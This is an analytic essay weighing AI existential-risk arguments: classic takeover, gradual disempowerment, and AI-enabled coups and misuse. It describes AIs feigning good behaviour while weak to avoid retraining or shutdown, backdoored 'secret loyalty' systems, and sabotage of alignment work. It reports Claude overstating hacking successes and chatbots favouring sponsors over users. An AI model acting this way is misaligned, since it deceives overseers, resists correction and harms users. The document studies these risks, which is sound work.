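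Instrumental convergence is a claim about tendencies. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that it depends on the system and its constraints, and does not imply that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Carlsmith agrees that whether the tendency holds is an empirical matter. A planner could in principle have a bad goal and never consider plans that involve taking power.

### Access, and the failure of correction

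MIRI observes that an AI system buried deep underground without a network connection could do little harm but would also be useless. People build AI to change things in the world, so they give it the access it needs to do so. Carlsmith adds that people will want to automate the pursuit of long-term aims, such as running a factory or winning an election. A firm that keeps a person in the loop may be slower than a rival that does not.

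Engineering ordinarily relies on trial and error, in which a company releases a product, finds the faults and fixes them. According to the classic argument, this stops working once an AI system is capable enough to anticipate the repair. Suppose a system is pursuing goal A and its developers want to give it goal B instead. Either that change or a shutdown would make A less likely to be achieved, so the system has a reason to prevent both. While it is too weak to resist, its best course is to behave as the developers wish.

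Developers therefore learn less from tests than they hope. MIRI compares testing to watching a candidate for high office play a board game, when he knows he is being observed, to judge whether he would abuse power. The first time a superintelligent system, one that far surpasses humans at everything, had a real opportunity to take over, people might not survive to learn from the result. MIRI also doubts that people could control such a system by deceiving it. When Anthropic altered a Claude model in 2024 so that every answer involved the Golden Gate Bridge, the model sometimes noticed the contradictions in its replies and tried to work around them.

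Detecting a dangerous AI system would not ensure that it was stopped. A cautious company might stop work on the system while a less cautious one carried on, and by then businesses might depend on AI so heavily that a shutdown would be very costly. MIRI assumes that a superintelligence would prepare several takeover attempts at once and need only one to succeed.

### What people would lose, and how soon

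Turing spoke of machines taking control, which would leave people marginal in a world they used to run. Carlsmith describes a similar but permanent outcome, which could come about through many AI systems without any one of them being dominant. He uses the date 2070 to keep readers focused on their own lifetimes, though his argument works for any date.

MIRI expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, mostly as a side effect of pursuing unrelated goals. Humans need air, food and sunlight, and the AI could use the same matter and energy for something else. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, who might build a rival superintelligence. MIRI said in early 2025 that it could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. Events would move fast after that. A mind that worked 10,000 times faster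 than a human one would do nearly 200 years of thinking in a week, and the waste and heat from self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

The second figure is the weaker of the two. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time however quickly someone plans them, but it expects a superintelligence to need fewer experiments and to favour very small machines that work quickly. An argument for extinction must also explain how AI could kill people who, as Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise, live all over the planet in very different circumstances. Ruining the biosphere would kill people wherever they live, but it would require far more industrial capacity than seizing a government, so permanent disempowerment is the easier conclusion to defend.

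Yoshua Bengio warns of a range of harms from AI. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he says AI agents may learn to form personal bonds with people and persuade them to act in ways that suit the agents, which would harm democracy long before any takeover. Later, AI might no longer need people to get things done in the physical world, and he calls the destruction of humanity "one extreme" of what could follow. He adds that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* gives his time frame for the extreme case as within a decade.

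### Do trained systems have goals at all?

Many chatbot users doubt the first premise for a more basic reason than its defenders expect. A model will argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next if asked, so it seems to have no goal of its own that could be wrong.

MIRI replies that having a "goal" need only mean pushing steadily towards an outcome. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but if an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. Long tasks in an unpredictable world require the same persistence, so MIRI expects systems to become more goal-directed as they get better at such tasks. It noted that the chatbots that seemed aimless were also bad at long projects.

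This is a good answer to the claim that AI systems cannot pursue goals, but it does not show that they would try to take over. An agent may overcome every obstacle to booking a flight and have no aim left once it has the ticket. The argument for takeover needs a goal that lasts across tasks, or a task so long that taking power would be useful before it ended. Carlsmith recognizes this and considers short-term objectives a promising safeguard. He worries that people will want agents to run companies for years, and that training on long tasks may produce long-term goals whether or not anyone intends it. He also says this is one of the parts of the argument where abstractions are most likely to mislead. Someone might show that a system plans in a loose sense and then draw conclusions that hold only for a much stricter kind of planning.

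If, as Bengio suggests, a model protects itself because it has absorbed human habits, it might act dangerously without any settled goal. But human writing also describes many people who obey the law, admit mistakes and retire when their term is up, and a model could absorb those habits too.

Bengio also rejects the idea that capable AI must come with hidden goals. He proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, which would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true instead of learning what a person would say or like to hear. Such a predictor would have no preferences about the state of the world, and developers could use it to block an agent's harmful actions. Bengio told Robert Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, that he now sees a path to avoiding unintended loss of control, which is partly why he thinks a dictatorship built with AI is probably the more likely catastrophe. He founded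 the non-profit LawZero to develop the method, but critics say it may arrive too late to matter. He concedes that nobody can guarantee the companies' current approach will fail.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection to the argument about goals on the day Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* he paraphrases them as holding that training reveals little about what a mind will want afterward. As his title hints, that reasoning may apply too broadly, since it would give people reason to fear any descendants who changed a great deal, including human ones. A defender can answer that human descendants would at least still need air and food.

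### Must a capable agent seek power?

Most people do not try to take over the world, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has joked that women are already an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer. Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends heavily on their circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. For an AI system that could gain power easily, seeking it would be like crossing the street for the cheque.

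Pinker and others also argue that humans want power because evolution rewarded it, and that AI systems have no such history. That would refute an argument from human nature, but the classic argument is that power is useful to any planner. The objection is stronger as a point about training. Nobody directed evolution to produce creatures that leave power alone, whereas developers can penalise every attempt to seize it that they notice. This might produce systems that don't even consider such plans, just as people rarely consider murder as a way to get a promotion.

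Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could disregard seizing power as an option, much as most people disregard murder, and says this would be great news. He has doubts because murder really is a bad way to get most of what people want, so they lose little by ignoring it, whereas a system with a bad goal and an accurate picture of the world would have to keep overlooking a method that worked. He calls this "a delicate dance", but his view is an intuition rather than a finding and may be wrong. Developers could succeed at training away the attempts to seize power that they can see, but it is an open question whether this would also remove the ones they can't see.

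### Could people keep such systems in check?

People already rely on agents who don't fully share their goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor, Bob, who cares about his own bank balance and not his client's. The client pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company account and relies on the law to deter theft. People could use similar incentives and restrictions with AI systems, and could also build systems with narrow abilities. A system that is brilliant at cancer research but knows nothing about hacking or persuasion would be useful and much less dangerous.

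The arrangement with Bob works because he can't empty the account unnoticed. A similar arrangement with AI systems would become less reliable as they got better at avoiding detection. Narrow systems may be hard to sell, because customers may prefer one flexible assistant to six specialised ones. A narrow skill can also be dangerous in itself, for example if a system excels at copying itself onto other computers. Limits on capability can delay a loss of control, but they stop being useful if competitors abandon them.

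The fourth premise depends heavily on how much time people have. In a LessWrong forum comment on *The Problem*, one reader argued that three years of work with roughly human-level systems before superintelligence would make takeover about three times less likely. The number is a personal guess, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete, because researchers could study near-human systems and use them to help control their successors. MIRI considers plans to align a superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI unsound, and Carlsmith warns that the helpers might not have an adequate plan either.

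Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superior AI would keep people around, because under the law of comparative advantage even someone who is better at everything gains from trade with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger party can gain more by overpowering the weaker one, and points out that people did not keep trading with horses after they invented the car. This reply works only if the AI is already strong enough to take what it wants easily, which the fourth premise has to establish.

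Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares complain most about their evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the AI start-up Mechanize, objects that their book offers vague theory, parables and a long story about a fictional AI instead of the proof readers would expect. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of what they say but finds that the book depends on two unstated premises and proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

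The complaint is fair to the extent that MIRI treats good behaviour in tests as uninformative about a system with a real chance to take over. If bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour cannot count against it, no test short of the catastrophe could show that the theory is wrong. But this problem mainly affects the last premise. Researchers can use systems that are nowhere near able to take over to study whether training instils unintended goals and whether agents with real tools resist correction.

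## The view that people will hand over control step by step

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies to AI systems even if those systems never disobey an order or resist a shutdown. They expect people to replace other people with machines one job and one decision at a time, usually for a sensible reason, until the economy, culture and the state hardly need human participation and no longer serve human needs. A conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed later that year. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

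### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets broadly give people things they want for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately control these institutions by voting, choosing what to buy and taking officials to court. The second is that institutions can't run without people. A ruler who starves the population soon runs short of soldiers and taxpayers, and a factory owner who needs skilled staff has to offer them something. Nobody designed this second protection, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

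If AI systems can do the work and the thinking, the second protection disappears and the first weakens, because shoppers without wages have little influence over what shops sell. Firms that hold back then lose out to competitors, since having a person check every decision makes them slower and more expensive. Armies and ministries face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as apps that are hard to put down, and that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

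Proponents of this view draw a comparison with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources. A government that can pay its police with oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes, and many such governments give citizens little say. Norway, however, grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because it was a democracy before it found any. Pensioners also do well in many countries long after anyone needs their labour. Nor does being needed guarantee protection, since slave societies depended on their slaves' labour and gave them little. Being needed evidently helps people, but it is not always enough, and votes, law and custom can protect them too.

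*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also challenges the argument's starting assumption that institutions today serve people well enough to notice and correct problems. If public understanding has already deteriorated, people may fail to recognise that they are gradually losing control. This would make the danger greater, but it would also mean that AI was speeding up an existing decline rather than starting one.

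### The economy

Earlier machines took over some skills and increased the demand for others. A weaver who lost his living to the power loom could in principle learn to repair looms. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may compete with people at almost everything, including the new jobs it creates. Most people live mainly on wages, so if AI replaced their work, their share of spending in the economy would fall and businesses would have less reason to make what they want. Managers would also have reason to let AI decide what to build and where to invest.

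This could begin before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with AI assistants, suggests that people will first have to compete with other people working with assistants. Suppose a newspaper's reporters let an assistant choose their angles because that is faster, and their stories drift away from what they would have thought important themselves. If the newspaper still beats a rival whose reporters work unaided, the drift will spread to other newspapers, even though every newsroom still has people in it.

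### Culture

Beliefs and customs have always depended on people to spread them, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to die out. This roughly limits how harmful a culture can become. If AI systems produce most songs, arguments and jokes, and increasingly exchange them with each other, ideas that are bad for people could spread without that limit. AI may also replace human companions, including the friends who might have talked someone out of a bad idea. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticises much of the wider argument but calls the point about the old limit on culture a great one.

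He doubts that the limit would disappear altogether. As long as people have most of the money, they decide which cultural products sell. Those who choose things that help them flourish will visibly do better than those who don't, and others will copy them. Kulveit replied beneath the post that this argument treats people's tastes as given, when culture largely forms them. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that influence how some of the richest Americans think.

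Another reader responded with the example of Voltaire, whom the French court read even though he was hostile to it, perhaps because no writer who flattered the aristocracy was as funny. AI could make wit much easier to produce. If a small share of the world's AI systems could produce material as engaging as what all the rest produce, groups that wanted people to stay in charge might compete quite well with very little money. Whether they would depends on how much more attention people give to material made with extra computing power, which nobody knows.

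### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Those people can refuse, and a government that expects refusal has to be careful how it treats them. The US federal government, for example, gets most of its revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. If a handful of AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, and software did the policing, leaders could ignore the public at less risk to themselves.

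Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Elected politicians would still sign the laws, but officials might come to regard human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the end point of this account as an effective bureaucratic state without real democratic participation. Kulveit and colleagues assume that such a state's security forces, strengthened by AI, could contain a revolt.

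Davidson sees nothing wrong with much of this if the AI systems are well aligned. Human officials can be selfish and incompetent, and he thinks refusing to hand decisions to something better could be a grave mistake. He would give every citizen an AI representative to look after their political interests. That might get people better laws, but it wouldn't preserve their autonomy, meaning their ability to set their own goals, unless they could understand what the representative did and dismiss it.

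### How a loss in one place speeds up the others

People who worry about AI's effect on one institution can place their hopes in another, but AI may be weakening that one at the same time. Those worried about wages can hope that the state will tax AI companies and share the money. Those worried about the state can hope that an informed public will vote for better leaders, and those worried about public opinion can point out that people still decide what to buy.

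In one possible scenario, most office work in a country goes to AI systems. Income tax from wages falls, so the treasury comes to depend on the companies that own the systems. Those companies then find it easier to get laws they like, perhaps one that lets an AI system sit on a company's board. Children who grow up with AI tutors and friends find the law unremarkable, and as voters they see no reason to repeal it. Further automation follows and wages fall again, without anyone having to intend the overall result.

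*Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, a follow-up to the original paper, argues that listeners often grasp one part of the argument and then avoid the rest. A researcher may accept that AI could make people less important to the economy but, instead of discussing how that would affect the state, ask whether machines will ever give good massages. Others treat the whole argument as a familiar story about AI systems seeking influence.

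The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't answer a difficulty that Davidson raises. He asks why the economy, culture and the state, if they reinforce each other and are all fairly good for people now, wouldn't keep each other good. A wealthy public can fund honest newspapers, which help it choose a government that protects its wealth. Feedback strengthens whatever is already happening, so to show that it will work against people, Kulveit and colleagues need to show that AI will push hard enough, early enough, to reverse the feedback's present direction. One of them had already warned Davidson that the feedback could easily go the wrong way, and was most concerned that people would come to admire handing over power quickly. The warning describes a possibility but doesn't yet give a reason to expect it.

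### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even if they live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need.

If an economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people direct falls from 100% to 5%, people will direct five times as many resources as before, but AI systems will direct nineteen times as many as people do. People might live very well until they have to bid against the rest of the economy for something scarce. If the price of electricity rises twentyfold, for example, their fivefold income will buy only a quarter as much electricity as before.

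A relative loss could become an absolute one without any attack, because human life takes land, water and energy, which might go to other uses in an economy that did not need people. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could follow. They also consider an outcome in which people survive but have no power, and Jedlička notes that they compare such people to cattle on an industrial farm.

Whether a relative loss of power puts people in danger depends on law as well as prices. A government could keep people safe, though relatively weak, by reserving enough farmland and electricity for them. It would have to keep doing so for as long as the rest of the economy wanted those resources, and people would have to retain enough influence to insist on it.

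### A collapse, and a guardian for everyone

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In the decisive case, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a permanent collapse.

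Her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation, weak security, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and the erosion of rights. For example, forged videos might lead people to distrust official announcements while cyberattacks weaken the country's banks and layoffs exhaust its welfare system. The country could survive any one of these, but together they could leave it too weak to absorb even an ordinary shock. A long power cut might then set off a run on the banks, and nobody would believe the government when it truthfully said that deposits were safe.

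Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, focuses on individuals. He expects AI to become so much better at making decisions that people reach a tipping point, after which deciding for themselves no longer makes sense. They might let AI choose their dinner, then their job, then their spouse. As they lost the skills they had stopped using, their own choices would get even worse and AI's advice would become harder to refuse. Institutions would add to the pressure by preferring AI's decisions to those of individuals.

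He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them in their own best interests. People in that position could either submit or assert themselves and do worse. A court can end a conservatorship when the person recovers, but if the same guardian looked after everyone, including the judges, it isn't obvious who would be competent to end it.

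Krook assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, but also that making one's own choices will become illogical if they turn out worse. These assumptions are in tension, because anyone who accepts the first has a good reason to keep making their own choices even when the results are worse. He could answer that people don't live by the first assumption and already give up freedom for convenience. That may well be true, but it would make his tipping point a prediction about habits, not logic. People might let a machine do their tax returns and still insist on choosing whom to marry, even if the machine would have picked someone better.

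The accounts differ most in how they end. In Kasirzadeh's, society breaks down, and people lose autonomy because little around them works. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy and the state to keep working, perhaps very well, but for purposes that are no longer human. In Krook's, machines serve people's interests, but people have no say in how. Spare capacity and paper records would help against the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but would do little to stop a state that worked perfectly from slowly drifting away from human purposes. Better alignment would remove much of the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe if it extended to the institutions that use AI. But it could also bring Krook's tipping point closer, because people have more reason to defer to a machine that deserves their trust.

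Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that gradual disempowerment still has no clear formal definition. This is a further problem for researchers who want to measure progress towards any of these endings.

### Who would own the machines?

Full automation would not necessarily reduce the share of income that goes to humans. If workers now receive $60 of every $100 an economy produces and owners receive $40, full automation could give all $100 to the owners, who would still be human. People who had lived on wages would receive nothing unless they also owned assets.

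Davidson builds his main objection on this. He agrees that automation could concentrate economic power in very few hands, but doesn't see how it would take power from everyone. Even if AI systems were allowed to earn wages, he expects competition to drive their pay down to about the cost of running them, because copying them would be so cheap. Governments could tax any income above that at more than 50% and give the money to people. People with savings could have AI systems invest for them, so they needn't be outwitted.

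Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state. Americans and Britons tend to think of property rights as very secure because their governments enforce them. Davidson asked why this should matter more after automation than it does today. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, and that automation would put nearly everyone in the pensioner's position.

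The same participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, however good their advisers. Anthropic later went public, in November 2026, though by then early investors had already made enormous gains. But rules that keep ordinary people out of such investments would presumably keep AI systems out too. The rules therefore help explain why some people might end up with far more than others, but not why machines would end up with more than people.

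The replies show that human ownership is less safe than it looks once nobody needs human work. They explain less well who would take the property away. If a small group of people took it, the outcome would be domination by that group, which others might also bring about on purpose. For everyone to be disempowered, that small group would have to lose control too.

### How would the last people in charge lose their power?

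Davidson thinks this is where the original paper is least concrete. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems are aligned and truthful, the systems will warn them that they are about to lose everything through competition, which gives them a strong reason to agree on limits. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can cooperate for as long as the others do. In notes he calls "very rough", Davidson guesses that all humans being disempowered even though the alignment problem is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

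Kulveit rejects the idea of a few dozen people in control. In his view, the head of a large institution often serves it rather than controls it, and an AI system that works for a government will be aligned to the government's interests rather than any official's. If the systems serve the state as such, people end up approving whatever they produce. If they serve a particular president, a republic has become a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would probably resist. Davidson wonders why, in the first case, officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the systems' goals.

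Kulveit offers the British monarchy as evidence that someone can keep formal power after losing real control. Many things in Britain still happen in the king's name. The tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. The king had a good deal of say over the money at first, but now he has practically none.

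But a reader of the exchange objected that kings did not simply drift out of power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs, with those examples behind them, gave way more peacefully. On this reading, the history resembles a takeover followed by surrenders. The reader conceded that persuasion also played a part. Commoners wrote most of the best books, many of them argued for giving more power to the people, and some aristocrats were convinced. So the monarchy supports the part of Kulveit's case that a title can outlast the power it once conferred, but not the claim that the power can disappear without a fight.

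People in charge could also give up too much control in less violent ways. In one author's scenario, a leader accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards. Other leaders may have to accept similar bargains to keep up, even if they care more about the future. Leaders who want to cooperate may also fail to agree on how to divide the benefits. Two countries might both be willing to trust a shared AI system but be unable to check it without revealing secrets to each other.

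Davidson built a version of the story that takes some of these difficulties into account and that he found coherent. Around twenty companies compete, and customers prefer systems that flatter them to ones that warn them about the distant future. The systems don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned and spend part of what they earn on their own aims. People increasingly think the systems have a right to do this. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that gives them only a tiny fraction of the value it creates. Nobody has to die in this scenario, so the leaders have only a weak selfish reason to prevent it.

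He still considers such large changes unlikely. A slight misalignment might not last, since people could put millions of AI systems to work on correcting it. If those systems were good enough to help, alignment would improve, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the classic one of power-seeking AI. The scenario requires that for decades they neither help enough nor sabotage the work. It also requires people to do little about a danger they can see developing, even though its slow pace should give them time to respond. He admits that alignment may be very hard, or may get harder as AI does more complex work.

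Subramanyam Sahoo proposes a more direct route to losing control in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). Policy myopia here means giving resources to whatever problem is attracting attention. When AI systems allocate resources this way very quickly, careful human discussion seems too slow, so institutions remove it. People then lose the ability to do the work, and later the ability to challenge the results, which makes the loss of control irreversible.

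The early steps are believable, because slow human decision-making makes it tempting to delegate. The last two need more support. People who can no longer run a system may still be able to stop it, replace its owner or hire experts from a country that still has them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish dependence and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, because people routinely delegate decisions and keep the means to change the rules. It would have to be shown separately that people would lose those means.

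### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual accounts leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens people. He finds that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. In both, the public is mostly a bystander, whereas in reality people decide what a new technology means for them, organise, and fight over it.

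People may resist handing over control to AI, though Krook doesn't expect them to. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost their livelihoods to them. The workers affected this time are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. People also tend to push back when they feel they are losing a freedom, so an AI system that keeps telling them what to do may provoke resistance.

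He also objects to the idea of a single worldwide path. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and worker protection, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. Neither is likely to adopt AI the way the United States does. Fear of advanced AI could also lead governments to restrict the technology before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", meaning a break in society's course caused by the expectation of a technological break.

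These objections make a smooth decline less likely, but people could still lose. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen its targets. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly interrupted it, and that humanity's past luck in escaping technological traps may not continue.

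When people resist matters more than whether they do. The screenwriters could stop production because the studios needed scripts and couldn't get good enough ones any other way. Once a studio can make films without writers, a writers' strike does it no harm. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose this kind of leverage, so strikes held before then are weak evidence of what later ones could achieve. Laws won early might still last if enough of them require a human decision and the countries that pass them can withstand moving more slowly than their rivals.

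Competition between countries could weaken such laws, but how strong this pressure would be is uncertain. A country that kept human judges might lose some growth and still feel no need to replace them. Keeping human officers in charge of air defence would be much harder if a neighbour's missiles left them no time to decide. Kulveit and colleagues show that the pressure exists across many institutions, but not that it is strong enough in each of them to overcome people who have noticed it.

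### Is human labour still needed?

In late 2026, the American economy still needed human labour. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs had fallen slightly. If the economy had begun to do without human labour on a large scale, the job market would probably have been weaker.

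Layoffs follow a similar pattern. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers have in recent years laid off or dismissed more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. But it also estimates that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, so for now AI is increasing demand for some kinds of human work while reducing it for others.

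The effects may be stronger for people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from a large American payroll company in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar fall. One explanation is that AI can replace what people learn from books more easily than what they learn on the job. If so, firms that save money by hiring fewer juniors may be creating a future shortage of experienced staff.

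That study covers a period before personal agents became common, and it can't rule out every other reason firms stopped hiring young programmers. The count of layoffs can be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may quietly leave vacancies unfilled and never appear in the count.

Employment figures can also miss a loss of control, because people could lose much of their influence over institutions while nearly all of them kept their jobs. A claims handler who approves whatever the software recommends still counts as employed, and so does a reporter whose AI assistant chooses her stories. A fall in the share of national income paid as wages, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, would be a better sign that institutions were ceasing to depend on people, though neither would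 show who was making the decisions.

Mass unemployment would confirm that machines could replace most workers, but it would not prove that people would lose control, because voters might tax the machines' owners and live comfortably on the proceeds. Low unemployment in 2026 is also weak evidence about 2036, because the argument concerns systems that can do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person, and employers have not yet had access to such systems.

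## The view that a few people will use AI to dominate the rest

Tom Davidson doubts that everyone could gradually lose power to AI, and thinks it much more likely that a few people will use AI to take power from everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how they might do it. On this view, other people are the main threat to human autonomy, and AI systems that obey every order make those people more dangerous.

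### Why rulers need people who might refuse

In December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough members got into the building to vote against the decree, and he withdrew it within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed robots controlled only by the president would probably have kept the members out.

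Rulers and coup plotters have always depended on people who could fail them in this way. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argued that AI could let an ever smaller group watch and control a population without enlisting millions of people to help. In this view, someone deliberately removes the need for people, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that stop needing people without anyone planning it.

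Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways to stage a coup with few human supporters:

- A head of state or a military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that one person.
- The people who build AI systems give them a secret loyalty. A military robot might pass every security test, enter service, and turn on the government when its maker gives the signal.
- A few senior people in a company or government keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and break into computers until they are strong enough to take over.

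People other than an AI developer's leaders could also give a system secret loyalties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that a single engineer, or an outsider who breaks into the developer's computers, could insert a backdoor, a hidden way to control the system. It also warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overthrows the existing political or military authority.

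Exclusive access could arise through ordinary business, because companies use AI systems internally as well as selling them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a company could acquire abilities this way that are normally found only in states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have. It also describes a seizure of power that nobody intends, in which a government comes to rely on a company's AI for its most important strategic work and can no longer risk opposing the company.

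No army can yet fight without people. Even an army that had automated nine-tenths of its work would need people to do the rest, and they could refuse to fuel the vehicles. But even partial automation helps someone plotting to seize power, because a plotter who needs fifty soldiers instead of ten thousand can choose the most loyal.

AI can also help select people for loyalty. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian speaker who ran propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. This person had Claude draft contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

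### Criminals with agents

Most malicious use of AI is much less ambitious than a coup. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) leads with a case from that year in which criminals used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless they were paid. They targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

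Agents were still unreliable tools for wrongdoing at that time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, found that Claude often overstated its successes. Claude reported stolen logins that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything.

By September 2026, AI was carrying out or coordinating most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described, while people picked the targets and looked over what they had stolen. In one operation, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic suspects the criminals belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group. These cases can't show how common such crimes are, because Anthropic sees only its own users and says it described its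 most notable cases, not typical ones.

Extortion reduces autonomy. A clinic that must either pay a ransom or have its patients' records published has lost options. But the criminals don't want to run the clinic, and they need it to stay solvent enough to pay. Their victims lose money and privacy, sometimes permanently, but they still govern themselves.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry more about people who want to kill than those who want money. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world, released poison gas on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. AI might give a group like that the expertise to make a pathogen, which could spread by itself. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that the chance of a catastrophic attack rises in proportion to the number of people able to carry one out. That is too simple, because hardly any of the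 biologists who have the skill today want to use it this way, but a single group with both the skill and the intent would be enough. Making a pathogen is the only way small-scale malicious use could directly cause a catastrophe. Such use could also cause one indirectly, through the measures frightened governments might take to prevent it.

### Companies that steer their users

A company can influence people without threatening them if they already ask its chatbot for advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants in an online experiment chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. The share who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when a chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when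 the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

The result is troubling because disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, and here it made no difference. But the funds were virtual and people chose only once, whereas a real saver might ask a second chatbot. The chatbot that recommended the better fund also left people better off than they would have been on their own.

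Chatbots will also put a sponsor ahead of the user when a company asks them to. FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026) summarises tests in which researchers set a sponsor's interests against the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a more expensive sponsored product in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 interrupted a purchase with a sponsored alternative in 94%. Both models are now about a year old, and the tests don't show how often companies create such conflicts in practice.

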